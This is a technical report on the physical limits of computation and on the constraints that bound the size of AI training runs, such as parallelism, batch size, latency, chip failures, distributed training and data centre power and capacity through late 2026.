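The theorem assumes an isolated system. Using it to limit computer speed also requires assuming that each operation produces a fully distinguishable state. *Fast quantum computation at arbitrarily low energy* (Jordan, 2017) describes a theoretical quantum computer that doesn't satisfy this second assumption. Its state is spread over many steps of the program at once, so each step changes the overall state only slightly. The machine passes through about three distinguishable states, however many operations the program has, so there is no upper limit on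 its speed per joule. But its simplest version needs an extra quantum bit for every step to keep track of its place in the program. Jordan concluded that a speed limit also requires assumptions about how densely a machine can store information and how fast signals travel.

### Size and information

The physicist Jacob Bekenstein proposed a limit on how much information an object can contain:

bits ≤ 2πRE / (ħc ln 2)

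R is the radius of a sphere that encloses the object, E is its total energy including its mass, and ħ is h/2π. For one kilogram in a one-litre sphere, the limit is about 1.6e42 bits. Bekenstein based the limit on thought experiments with black holes. If an object held more information than the limit allows, dropping it into a black hole could reduce the total entropy of the universe, which would violate the second law of thermodynamics.

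The bound applies to a complete object whose own gravity is weak, and it depends on how one defines the three quantities. *The Bekenstein Bound* (2018) points out that a theory with enough different kinds of particle would violate it under some definitions. In *How does the entropy/information bound work?*, Bekenstein argued that the bound holds in several supposed counterexamples of this kind. The dispute makes little difference for ordinary matter. The bound counts the energy in mass, and in *Optimizing entropy bounds for macroscopic systems*, Bekenstein (2014) derived limits that are usually much tighter for everyday objects.

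### A one-kilogram computer

Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculated how fast a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could run if it turned all its mass into usable energy. That energy is 9e16 joules, so at 4E/h the computer could perform 5.4e50 operations per second. Dividing the energy among more logic gates wouldn't change the total rate, because each gate would run proportionally slower.

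Memory depends on how many different states the energy can take within the litre. Lloyd treated the contents as pure radiation and estimated 2.1e31 bits, which is far below Bekenstein's bound. Each bit could change about 2.5e19 times per second.

Radiation with this much energy in a litre would have a temperature of about 590 million degrees. Its pressure would be about 3e19 pascals, or 300 trillion times atmospheric pressure, and no known material could contain it. Lloyd compared the machine's memory to a thermonuclear explosion.

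Even if someone could contain and control the radiation, the computer would have to correct its errors, and each correction sends heat outside. The surface can radiate away about 7e40 erroneous bits per second, so the machine could tolerate only about one error in every 10 billion operations. At that rate it would give off 4e26 watts, slightly more than the Sun, and would have to take in energy at the same rate. Lloyd concluded that it would have to run well below its maximum speed.

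He also considered a kilogram of ordinary matter that stores one bit on each atomic nucleus. With about 1e25 nuclei, each changing 1e15 times per second, it would perform 1e40 operations per second without turning any mass into energy. Even if only one operation in a billion erased a bit, Landauer's limit implies that this litre of matter would give off at least 29 gigawatts of heat at room temperature. Reading the whole memory at 1e12 bits per second would take about 300,000 years.

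### Waiting for signals

Light travels about 300,000 kilometres in a second, so in one cycle of a 1 GHz clock, which is a billionth of a second, it travels about 30 centimetres. In a machine wider than that, no signal can get from one side to the other within a cycle.

| Width of the machine | Time for light to cross | Cycles of a 1 GHz clock |
|---|---|---|
| 30 centimetres | 1 nanosecond | 1 |
| 1 kilometre | 3.3 microseconds | 3,300 |
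| 12,700 kilometres (the Earth) | 42 milliseconds | 42 million |

Suppose a calculation has a trillion steps, and each one needs the previous result from the far side of the machine. Sending the signals alone would take 17 minutes in the smallest of these machines, 39 days in the one a kilometre wide and about 1,300 years in the one the size of the Earth. The larger machines could avoid the extra delay by running the calculation in one small corner, but then the rest of the hardware would not speed it up.

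Communication delays barely slow tasks that split into independent pieces. In a search for an encryption key, for example, each processor can try its own range of keys and report back only if it succeeds. Even in the Earth-sized machine, sending out the instructions and returning the answer would add less than a tenth of a second.

Most tasks are a mixture. If a fraction s of the work has to run in sequence and N processors can share the rest, Amdahl's law gives

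speed-up = 1 / (s + (1 - s)/N)

If 1% of a task must run in sequence, a thousand processors make the task 91 times faster, and no number of processors can make it more than 100 times faster. Training a neural network also mixes sequential and parallel work, since each update depends on the previous one but different processors can work on different examples in a batch.

Distance can slow down even work that looks easy to divide. Suppose processors fill a three-dimensional space and a signal passes from one to the next in each step. In t steps, signals from only about t³ processors can reach the one that gives the answer, and each has time for at most t operations. A calculation with T operations therefore needs at least about T^(1/4) steps, or T^(1/3) if the processors lie on a flat surface. Fisher proved this limit in 1988, and Markov (2014) calls it reasonably tight in *Limits on Fundamental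 Limits to Computation*.

For example, the textbook method for multiplying two 10,000 × 10,000 matrices takes 1e12 multiplications. Unlimited processors with instant communication could finish in about 15 steps by doing all the multiplications at once and then adding the results in pairs. In three-dimensional space, the same work needs about 1,000 steps, ignoring constant factors.

### Getting rid of heat

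A computer produces heat throughout its volume but can lose it only through its surface. If a sphere of radius R produces p watts per cubic metre, each square metre of its surface must lose pR/3 watts. The table uses an assumed p of one kilowatt per litre, or a million watts per cubic metre.

| Radius | Total heat | Heat per square metre of surface |
|---|---|---|
| 10 centimetres | 4.2 kilowatts | 33 kilowatts |
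| 1 metre | 4.2 megawatts | 330 kilowatts |
| 10 metres | 4.2 gigawatts | 3.3 megawatts |
| 100 metres | 4.2 terawatts | 33 megawatts |

At a radius of about 190 metres, each square metre of the computer's surface would have to shed about 63 megawatts of heat, as much as a square metre of the Sun's surface.

Pumping coolant through the machine removes heat much faster than radiation does, but the coolant still has to leave through the outer boundary. Fins or folds don't avoid the problem, because their heat must pass through any simple surface drawn around the whole machine. If a cooling system can carry only so much heat through each square metre, an ordinary computer's speed can grow only with its surface area. Earley concludes that in a large machine only the equivalent of an outer shell can compute, though the interior could still hold memory.

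Reversible computers, which avoid erasing information, do better because each of their operations uses less energy when it runs more slowly. If each cubic metre does r operations per second, the energy per operation is proportional to r, so the heat per cubic metre is proportional to r². If the computer has volume V and surface area A, its total heat V × r² can be at most proportional to A, so its total speed V × r can grow as √(A × V). Earley proves that, over a wide range of sizes, no computer can scale better than this.

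Heat also tightens Fisher's limit. *Realizable Circuit Complexity* (2025) adds the constraint that erased information must leave through the computer's surface. If every operation erases a bit, a three-dimensional computer can do only about t² operations in each of t steps, so a calculation with 1e24 operations needs at least 1e8 steps instead of 1e6.

A designer can flatten the machine to give it more surface, but that makes it wider. The sphere with a radius of 10 metres has the same volume as a disc 1 metre thick and 73 metres across. Cooling the disc through its two faces reduces the heat per square metre from 3.3 megawatts to 0.5, but signals take almost four times as long to cross it.

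### Gravity

A mass m becomes a black hole if it fits inside a radius of about 2Gm/c², where G is the gravitational constant. The most mass a machine can have without collapsing is therefore proportional to its radius, while its volume grows as the cube of its radius, so very large computers have to be less dense than small ones. In *Physical limits on information processing*, Hsu combined this with the Margolus-Levitin theorem and found that the maximum operations per second also grow only in proportion to the radius. A machine with a radius of one metre and more than 100 times the mass of the Earth would reach the limit for its size, about 4e77 operations per second.

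The limits grow at very different rates as a machine gets larger:

| What limits the speed | Gain from ten times the radius |
|---|---|
| Energy, at constant density | 1,000 times |
| Heat, in a reversible computer | 316 times |
| Heat, in an ordinary computer | 100 times |
| Gravitational collapse | 10 times |

A sphere as dense as water would become a black hole only at a radius of about 400 million kilometres and a mass of 140 million Suns. Ordinary chips would fail under the pressure inside a much smaller sphere. At the centre of a solid ball of silicon with a radius of 1,150 kilometres, two thirds that of the Moon, the pressure would already be about 10,000 times atmospheric pressure.

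Gravity also limits how fast a single processor can do one step after another. A heavier processor has more energy and could take less time per step, but it must be larger to avoid collapse, so signals take longer to cross it. Gorelik (2009), in *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics*, found that the best compromise allows about 1e43 steps per second, whatever the mass. A larger machine can exceed this rate only by doing many operations at once.

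Lloyd considered what would happen if his one-kilogram computer were compressed into a black hole. A signal could travel around it in about the time one bit takes to change, so communication between its parts would no longer slow the computation. It would hold only 3.8e16 bits, or about 5 petabytes, and would evaporate in about 1e-19 seconds. Physicists would need a theory of quantum gravity, which they don't yet have, to know whether it could compute at all.

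### The distance from today's machines

Reilly and Lloyd (2025), in *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers*, estimate that all the world's electronic computers together perform about 1e21 operations per second. This is probably too low, since a million H100s running at their peak rate would reach it. But even if the true figure were a thousand times higher, Lloyd's one-kilogram machine would be 5e26 times faster.

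Nearly all the energy in a real computer is in the mass of its atoms, where it does no computing. Chips also operate far more slowly than quantum mechanics allows for the energy they use. Reilly and Lloyd estimate that a modern transistor uses about 1e-16 joules per operation. The Margolus-Levitin theorem would allow a change of state in 1.7e-18 seconds with that energy, but one cycle of a 1 GHz clock takes 600 million times longer. Lloyd notes that some small quantum computers already change their bits as fast as the theorem allows for the energy involved, so the limit isn't unrealistic for single operations.

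In 2000 Lloyd calculated that computers would take another 250 years to reach his limits even if they kept improving at the rate of Moore's law, which he thought highly unlikely. Markov considered such limits "too loose to obstruct the performance of practical computers", and noted that the chip industry expected only 10 to 20 more years of Moore's law.

Signal speed and heat removal already affect ordinary chips. In one cycle at 5 GHz, light travels 6 centimetres, and signals in a chip's thin wires are much slower, so they can't cross the chip in a single cycle. In 2004 Intel cancelled a 4 GHz processor because it produced too much heat in too small an area. Manufacturers have since relied mainly on putting more processors on each chip, which helps only with work that can run in parallel.

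## How many chips can work on one training run?

Chips can share the work of training only up to a point, because the layers of a network run in order and each update of the parameters depends on the one before. In *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) estimated this limit for a run that must finish within three months. With 2024 hardware, chips would spend much of their time waiting for data in runs above about 2e28 FLOP, and no number of chips could finish a run above about 2e31 FLOP on time. The largest known run used 5e26 FLOP, one fortieth of the first threshold. Later measurements suggest that both thresholds are higher, mainly because training tolerates larger batches than Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed.

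### What has to happen in order

A large transformer is a stack of roughly 100 layers. In the simplified network that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph analyse, each layer multiplies its input by two large matrices of parameters, one after the other, and passes the result to the next layer. The backward calculation then goes through the stack in reverse, and the next batch can't start until the parameters are updated.

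Suppose a run uses 40 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million. It makes 10 million updates, so finishing in 90 days allows 0.78 seconds per update. With 100 layers, each update includes at least 400 multiplications that have to run one after another, which leaves about 2 milliseconds for each. More chips can make each multiplication faster, but they can't run these 400 in parallel.

### Four ways to divide the work

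Within each step, there are four ways to share the work between chips:

| Method | What each chip holds | What it sends | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | A copy of the model and a share of the batch | Gradients, the directions in which its share of the batch would move each parameter | Once per update |
| Pipeline parallelism | Some of the layers | The output of its last layer | Whenever tokens pass to the next chip's layers |
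| Tensor parallelism | A piece of each matrix | Partial results that the chips have to add together | After every one or two multiplications |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the sub-networks ("experts") of a sparse model | Each token's data, to the chip with the right expert | At every sparse layer |

In practice, each copy of a large model in data parallelism is split across many chips using the other methods. To add up the gradients, each copy has to receive about two numbers per parameter, however many copies there are. For a trillion parameters at 16 bits, each copy receives about 4 terabytes per update.

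Pipeline parallelism sends much less data, but it can leave chips idle. If eight groups of chips each hold an eighth of the layers and the whole batch goes through in one piece, only one group works at a time. Developers therefore cut the batch into microbatches that follow each other through the pipeline. With P groups and m microbatches, the simplest schedule leaves each group idle for a fraction

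(P - 1) / (P - 1 + m)

of the time. For eight groups, this is 88% with one microbatch and 18% with 32. A cleverer schedule removes the idle time completely if there are at least 2P - 1 microbatches, but it needs about twice as much memory.

Tensor parallelism needs the most frequent communication, so developers usually confine it to small groups of chips with very fast links. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, a shorter account of the same research, gives the example of Falcon-180B, whose developers trained it on 4,096 chips. They used 64 copies of the model, divided each copy into eight pipeline stages, and split each matrix into eight pieces.

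Combining methods reduces total network traffic. Traffic grows in proportion to the number of copies in data parallelism and the number of stages in pipeline parallelism, but only with the square root of the number of pieces in tensor parallelism. If traffic were the only concern, a developer with 16 times as many chips should use twice as many copies, twice as many stages and four times as many pieces.

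### How large a batch can be

Larger batches provide more tokens for data and pipeline parallelism to divide, and they reduce the number of updates that must be done one after another. But a batch is a random sample of the data, used to estimate which way to move the parameters. Once the estimate is accurate, a larger sample adds little.

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, worked out how much. When an update moves the parameters a small distance, the loss falls in proportion to the distance, but the curvature of the loss adds a penalty that grows with its square. Noise in the estimate makes the penalty larger, by an amount inversely proportional to the batch size b. With the best distance for each batch size, the fall in loss from one update is

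ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B/b)

where ΔL_max is the fall with an unlimited batch and B is the "noise scale", which measures how much the gradient varies between examples compared with its average. If b is much smaller than B, doubling the batch almost doubles the progress per update. If b is much larger, doubling it achieves almost nothing.

Over a whole run, the formula implies a trade between the number of updates S and the number of training examples E needed to reach a given loss:

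(S/S_min - 1) × (E/E_min - 1) = 1

The critical batch size is E_min/S_min, which should be about equal to the noise scale. The table shows the cost of departing from it.

| Batch size, relative to the critical size | Updates, relative to the minimum | Data and compute, relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 |

McCandlish and his colleagues tested the theory on eight tasks, from recognising handwritten digits to playing the video game Dota 2. The noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within about a factor of ten, and it grew as the loss fell during training. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph explain that it grows because when a model's predictions are already close to correct, it takes more examples to detect which way they are wrong. They infer that the critical batch size is inversely proportional to the reducible loss, so it should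 grow as about the sixth root of training compute. A run with a million times more compute could then use batches ten times larger.

### Why small pieces leave a chip idle

Fetching numbers from memory takes time as well as energy. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes n³ multiplications, each with an addition. The chip reads two matrices and writes one, which moves 3n² numbers, so it does n/3 multiplications for each number it moves. In 8-bit arithmetic, where each number is one byte, an H100 can do about 1e15 multiplications per second, while its memory delivers 3.35e12 bytes per second. The chip has to do about 299 multiplications per byte to stay busy, so n must be at least about 900. If n is only 225, the chip spends about 75% of its time waiting for memory.

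A chip's speed depends on all three dimensions of the multiplication. If a chip handles only 100 tokens at a time, it does fewer than 100 multiplications per byte, however large its piece of the matrix is, so it runs at no more than a third of its peak rate. This makes it hard to cut a batch into many microbatches.

The network sets a stricter minimum. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph treat a server of eight H100s as one unit, connected to other servers by InfiniBand, a common type of fast network. To avoid waiting for the others, each server needs a piece of matrix containing about 26,400 × 26,400 numbers. A whole matrix of Falcon-180B, 12,288 × 49,152 by their figures, contains slightly fewer numbers than that, so splitting it between servers would slow them down.

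These minimum sizes limit the number of servers that can work efficiently. Take a model with 12.5 trillion parameters in 100 layers, trained with batches of 4 million tokens:

- Each layer can go to a different group of servers, which gives 100 pipeline stages.
- Each matrix has about 6.3e10 parameters, enough for 90 pieces of the minimum size.
- To keep 100 stages busy, the pipeline needs about 200 microbatches, and each server should handle at least 591 tokens at a time. This leaves enough tokens for 34 copies of the model.

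Multiplying these gives about 300,000 servers, or 2.4 million H100s. At full speed, they would do about 2e28 FLOP in three months, which is what this model needs at 20 tokens per parameter. A model with twice as many parameters would need four times the compute, because it would also train on twice as many tokens. But its larger matrices would keep only twice as many servers busy, so finishing in three months would require many more servers than it could use efficiently.

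A fuller simulation also put the ceiling at 2e28 FLOP for ordinary models, and put it at 7e28 for sparse ones. It defined the ceiling as the point where utilisation falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. For the older and slower A100, the ceiling for ordinary models was higher, at 3e28, because NVIDIA has since sped up its chips more than the links between them.

A developer can go beyond this ceiling by paying for chips that sit idle part of the time. Where bandwidth is the limit, utilisation might be inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of chips, so eight times as many chips would work four times as fast. Adding chips can keep shortening the run until delays prevent it from getting any shorter.

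### The latency limit

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that even a tiny multiplication takes at least about 4.5 microseconds to start and finish on an A100. Sending even a very short message between chips also takes microseconds, so they assumed a total delay t of 9 microseconds per multiplication, which adding chips doesn't reduce.

In a model with L layers, each update includes two multiplications per layer on the way forward and two on the way back, one after another. It therefore takes at least 4Lt seconds. Training N parameters on 20N tokens in batches of b tokens takes 20N/b updates, so

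length of the run ≥ 4Lt × 20N/b = 80NLt/b

With 100 layers and t = 9 microseconds, an update takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. Three months is about 7.8 million seconds, enough for 2.2 billion updates. At 4 million tokens each, the run can process 8.7e15 tokens, which suits a model with 4.3e14 parameters, or 430 trillion. The training compute is

6 × 4.3e14 × 8.7e15 ≈ 2e31 FLOP

This limit is 40,000 times the compute of the largest known run. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach the limit in six or seven years. To get that far, a developer would have to minimise delay even if that left chips idle. With a schedule that uses chips efficiently, the latency limit is nine times lower, at about 3e30 FLOP.

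The calculation does not account for the limited supply of text. The largest known datasets have about 40 trillion tokens, so training on 8.7e15 tokens would take more than 200 passes through a dataset of that size. Even the run at 2e28 FLOP would need about six passes. Training on fewer tokens per parameter would ease both problems, but the model would perform worse for the same compute.

For a fixed length of run, the largest possible N is proportional to b/(Lt), and compute grows with the square of N. Doubling the batch size therefore quadruples the maximum compute, while doubling the number of layers cuts it to a quarter. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph kept b/L constant because they expected batch size and the number of layers to grow at about the same rate. Their evidence for layers came from the models in the Chinchilla study, where the number of layers grew as N^0.27. However, that trend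 reflects the designers' choices, and the study didn't test whether shallower models would have done as well.

The assumption about how batch size grows with compute matters even more. A 2024 paper on DeepSeek's first large model reported that the best batch size grew as about the cube root of compute instead of the sixth root. The effect compounds, because a larger run allows a larger batch, which allows an even larger run. Cube-root growth would raise the latency ceiling to 3e36 FLOP, about 20 times what a year of the world's energy could power, even at the estimated efficiency ceiling for present chip technology. Under this assumption, latency would never be the binding limit.

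### Measured batch sizes

Since 2024, several groups have measured how batch size can grow. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024), Zhang, Morwani and colleagues trained models with 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters. They defined the critical batch size as the one that needs 20% more data than a small batch. By McCandlish's formula, this is only about a fifth of his critical size. With the amount of data fixed, making the model ten times larger raised the critical size by only about 22%. With more data, it grew roughly as the square root of the number of tokens. When Epoch AI put this result into its simulation, the point where utilisation falls moved from 2e28 to 3e30 FLOP.

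For a training run of 40 trillion tokens, Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a critical batch size of about 44 million tokens, 11 times the size Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used. But the longest run behind the formula used about 24 billion tokens, so this estimate extrapolates the trend to more than a thousand times as many tokens.

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured how the largest batch size that does not noticeably raise the loss changes during training. They took saved versions of two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, from different points in training and trained each version for 2 billion more tokens at several batch sizes. The largest usable batch size started near zero, rose quickly and then leveled off at around 17 million tokens for both models. If no run could use larger batches than that, the latency ceiling would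 be about 4e32 FLOP.

They defined "noticeably" as an increase of more than 0.01, which they admit was arbitrary. That threshold is quite generous, given that Chinchilla's loss was only about 0.026 lower than Gopher's. However, they also tested the result by starting a 1-billion-parameter run with small batches and doubling the batch size twice during training. The model reached a slightly lower loss than the original with 43% fewer updates.

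In the same experiments, the noise scale underestimated the measured critical batch size by several orders of magnitude, which casts doubt on its use as a practical guide. The 2018 theory assumes the simplest form of gradient descent, while most developers of language models use Adam or its variant AdamW, which adjust the step for each parameter separately. The usual shortcut for calculating the noise scale also assumes that the loss has the same curvature in all directions.

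McCandlish's formula also implies that the smallest batch always makes the best use of data. With AdamW this isn't true. Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, replaced the data term in the Chinchilla formula with separate terms for batch size and number of updates. For a fixed amount of data D, the loss is then lowest at a batch size of 0.667 × D^0.566 tokens. Schaipp compares this with three earlier formulas. For 40 trillion tokens, and texts of 4,096 tokens where a formula depends on their length, the four give:

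| Formula | Best batch size for 40 trillion tokens |
|---|---|
| Bergsma and colleagues (2025) | 20 million |
| Schaipp | 33 million |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | 34 million |
| DeepSeek (2024) | 200 million |

The two middle formulas agree partly because they come from the same training runs. Schaipp's fit to those runs implies that a large enough model could predict text almost perfectly, which can't be right, so the formula may not hold far outside the range of the data. Still, all four results are at least five times the 4 million tokens in the original calculation. A batch ten times larger, with the same number of layers, would raise both ceilings a hundredfold, to 2e30 and 2e33 FLOP.

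Developers already use such batches. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model with up to 16 million tokens per batch, and DeepSeek-V3 used about 63 million with only 61 layers. DeepSeek-V3's ratio of batch size to layers is about 26 times the ratio in the latency calculation, which would raise the ceiling several hundredfold. But because DeepSeek-V3 is a sparse model, it needs more tokens per active parameter and therefore more updates, which offsets part of the gain.

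A better optimiser can make large batches less wasteful. *Which Algorithmic Choices Matter at Which Batch Sizes?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2019) found that Adam has a much larger critical batch size than simple gradient descent. Muon, a newer optimiser that adjusts each matrix as a whole, may raise it further. *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (Essential AI, 2025) compared Muon with AdamW on models with up to 4 billion parameters and batches of up to 16 million tokens. AdamW needed more tokens to reach the same loss, and the proportion of extra tokens did not shrink as batches grew. A developer using Muon could therefore finish sooner with the same number of chips, or in the same time with fewer.

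This comparison doesn't show that Muon has a larger critical batch size, because an optimiser can need less data at every batch size and still start to lose efficiency at the same size. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) measured Muon's critical batch size on a model with 320 million parameters and found it comparable to AdamW's or larger. Neither result suggests a tenfold or greater gain, so Muon alone probably wouldn't change the ceilings much.

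### Faster links and failing chips

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph also simulated better hardware. The table gives the largest efficient three-month run for an ordinary model.

| Hardware | Training compute in FLOP |
|---|---|
| H100s in servers of eight | 2e28 |
| The same, with all delays cut to a tenth | 1e29 |
| All chips linked as fast as those within a server | 4e29 |
| Both improvements | 5e31 |
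| Both, with unlimited network bandwidth | 9e31 |

Either improvement alone helps by a factor of 5 to 20, and both together help by a factor of about 2,500. Manufacturers have made more progress on bandwidth. NVIDIA's standard H100 server links eight chips at full speed, and its newer racks link 72. Google uses optical switches to connect up to 9,216 of its Ironwood chips, released in 2025, in one group.

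Faster chips offset part of this gain. Rubin's links carry four times as much data per second as the H100's, and its 16-bit arithmetic is also about four times faster, so the ratio of link speed to arithmetic speed is about the same. Rubin's 8-bit arithmetic is almost nine times faster than the H100's, so the ratio is lower for 8-bit work.

According to Epoch AI, latency has improved more slowly since 2017 than any other important measure of hardware. Optical links can carry more data over longer distances than copper, but light in glass fibre takes about half a microsecond to travel 100 metres. That is a small part of a 9-microsecond delay, but it would be more than half if engineers cut the total delay to 0.9 microseconds. Chips that exchange results after every multiplication would then have to be close together.

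No known run is large enough to test the predicted fall in utilisation. Meta reported utilisation of 38% to 43% for its largest Llama 3 model, on up to 16,384 H100s, and the estimates for Grok 4 imply about 56% on a much larger cluster. Differences in software and in the quality of the estimates could explain the gap. Even the guesses for 2026 models, around 1e27 FLOP, are only a twentieth of the first ceiling. If training compute grew fivefold a year from there, runs would reach that ceiling in a little under two years.

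The simulation assumes that chips never fail. During 54 days of training Llama 3, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, or one every three hours, most of them due to hardware. If chips fail at the same rate in larger clusters, 100,000 of them would cause an interruption every half hour, and the 2.4 million in the example above would cause one every 76 seconds.

After an interruption, the developer usually restarts the whole run from its last saved state. If each restart took ten minutes, including redoing the lost work, a cluster with half an hour of progress between failures would lose a quarter of its time. With 76 seconds between failures, it would make almost no progress. A run of that size would need spare chips that can take over while the others continue. Meta's run still spent more than 90% of its time on useful training. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect failures to be manageable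 even with a million chips, and Epoch AI doesn't consider them a fundamental limit.

### Training across distant sites

A single site may not have enough electricity for the largest runs, so some developers connect several. According to *PowerScale* (Mehboob and Zink, 2026), Microsoft links data centres in different US states to train single models, and Google spreads its largest runs over several campuses and cities.

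They give the time for two sites to exchange an update as

2d/c + M/W

where d is the distance, c the speed of the signal, M the amount of data and W the bandwidth of the link. Suppose two sites are 1,000 kilometres apart and each has a copy of a model with a trillion 16-bit parameters. In glass fibre, the first term is about 10 milliseconds. The gradients take up 2 terabytes, so a link that carries a terabit (1e12 bits) per second needs 16 seconds to send them. If the run makes a million updates in 90 days, there are only about 8 seconds between updates. The main problem for data parallelism is therefore bandwidth and not distance. For tensor parallelism, a delay of 10 milliseconds after every multiplication would be far too long.

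A developer can pay for faster links or let the sites communicate less often. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind introduced DiLoCo, which takes the second approach. Every site starts with the same parameters and trains on its own share of the data for several hundred ordinary updates. The sites then average their parameter changes, and a second optimiser uses this average to update the shared model. In the example above, exchanging data every 100 updates would give the sites 13 minutes for a 16-second transfer.

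In the original DiLoCo experiments, eight groups of chips exchanged data every 500 updates, which cut communication by a factor of 500. With models of up to 400 million parameters, DiLoCo did about as well as ordinary training with batches eight times as large. It did slightly worse than a single group making eight times as many updates on the same total amount of data, which would have taken eight times as long. Google researchers later tested models with up to a few billion parameters and reported that DiLoCo's results improve relative to ordinary training as models grow.

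The company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo in 2024 to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. Up to 14 servers on three continents took part. They exchanged data only every 100 updates and compressed it to a quarter of its size, which together reduced the amount of data exchanged by a factor of about 400. This shows that the method works over ordinary internet connections. But the run used only about 6e22 FLOP, over 8,000 times less than the largest known run. There was also no ordinary run of the same model for comparison, so the result doesn't show how much the method reduced the model's quality.

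Sites that wait for each other also waste energy, because idle chips still draw 25% to 35% of their peak power, according to Mehboob and Zink. In their system, nearby sites synchronise often, while distant regions exchange combined updates less frequently and without waiting. In a simulation of 100 sites, this used up to 3.9 times less energy than sending every update to one central point, and training took about as long. They have not yet shown this in a real run, and the regions' copies of the model can diverge when they continue without waiting.

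DiLoCo can also ease the latency limit, because several sites make updates at the same time. With eight sites, each makes an eighth as many updates in sequence, as if the batch were eight times larger. If the model learned equally well, the limit would rise 64-fold. But the evidence so far comes from small models. Eventually the sites would also learn much the same thing from different data, which is the same reason very large batches bring little benefit.

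### Does reinforcement learning relax the limit?

In reinforcement learning, much of the computation goes into generating attempts at problems, and each attempt is independent of the others. A chip that generates attempts needs a recent copy of the model and sends back only text and scores. An attempt of 10,000 tokens takes up tens of kilobytes, while the gradients of a large model take up terabytes. Developers can therefore put this work on distant or poorly connected chips. Prime Intellect did this in 2025 with a model of 32 billion parameters, using computers contributed from around the world.

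Reinforcement learning may also allow larger batches. McCandlish and his colleagues predicted that complex tasks would have a larger noise scale, because chance affects the outcome and it is hard to tell which actions led to success. Their Dota 2 system could use batches of millions of time steps, while a few thousand were enough for simple Atari games. This evidence comes from games in 2018, so it is a weak guide to the right batch size for language models.

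However, writing an attempt takes a long sequence of steps, because a model produces one token at a time. With 100 layers, two multiplications per layer and 9 microseconds per multiplication, a token takes at least 1.8 milliseconds. An attempt of 10,000 tokens then takes 18 seconds, and one of a million tokens takes half an hour. If every update had to wait for new million-token attempts, a training run could make only about 4,300 updates in three months.

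Developers can avoid some of this delay by training on attempts from a slightly older version of the model, but those attempts become less useful as the model changes. Reinforcement learning makes it easier to use many scattered chips at once, though long attempts limit how many times a model can learn from its own results.

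## How much power and how many chips can be assembled?

The chips and electricity that a developer can assemble limit the size of a training run. In November 2026 the largest AI data centre had a computing capacity equal to about 1.5 million H100s, and companies plan to more than double that by early 2028. Shortages of electricity, memory and chips slow this growth. Money and a few years can ease most of these shortages, so how much a developer can assemble depends largely on how long it can wait.

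### The largest data centres

Epoch AI estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. It reports IT power, which is the power available for computing hardware, and capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total peak speed. These were its five largest sites in late November 2026:

| Site | Owner | IT power in megawatts | H100-equivalents |
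|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon, for Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle, for OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

Cooling and other overheads add 20% to 50%, so Colossus 2 may need 1.5 to 1.9 gigawatts at its peak. New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but less computing capacity, because its Amazon chips use about 1,270 watts per H100-equivalent, compared with about 810 for Abilene's.

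About 80% of the power figures should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). That ranking, from early November, still had Colossus 2 second, at 946 megawatts.

Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. The record for power has grown by a factor of only 2.3 a year, doubling every ten months. The ratio of these growth rates is about 1.4, which matches the usual yearly improvement in the energy efficiency of chips.

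A gigawatt site takes about 2.1 years to build. Epoch AI counts from when land clearing is first visible until the whole facility has a gigawatt of power, so the figure leaves out any earlier time spent finding a site and ordering equipment.

The largest planned site by power is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, which should reach 2,263 megawatts of IT power in 2028. Meta's Hyperion should have less power but 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, according to Epoch AI. Going from 1.5 million to 3.7 million in 13 months would be a doubling about every ten months, slower than the recent pace. Since construction takes about two years, few unknown sites are likely to overtake Hyperion by that date.

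### What one site could train

If a developer used all of Colossus 2 for 90 days at 40% utilisation, it could do

1.5e6 chips × 1e15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.8e6 seconds ≈ 5e27 FLOP

This is ten times the largest known training run. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected slow links between H100s to start wasting much of the chips' time at four times this size.

The calculation uses the H100's 16-bit speed, but *Largest AI Data Center* explains that Epoch AI compares chips by their 8-bit speed. An 8-bit run could do about 9e27 FLOP. The 16-bit figure is less certain because some newer chips, such as Rubin, have gained much more speed at 8 bits than at 16.

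A company rarely gives a whole site to one run, because it also needs chips for experiments and for serving users. Epoch AI estimates that AI's power demand splits roughly equally between these two uses and training. With a third of Colossus 2, the run above would come to about 1.6e27 FLOP, close to the informal guesses for the largest models of 2026.

A site can also have several users. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as users of Colossus 2. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), some developers rent most of their computing capacity from other companies, so their chips may be in many places. Sites also open in stages. Abilene had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in September 2025 and took another 14 months to reach a million, so a run that started early could have used only a small part of the final site.

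### Checking a forecast from 2024

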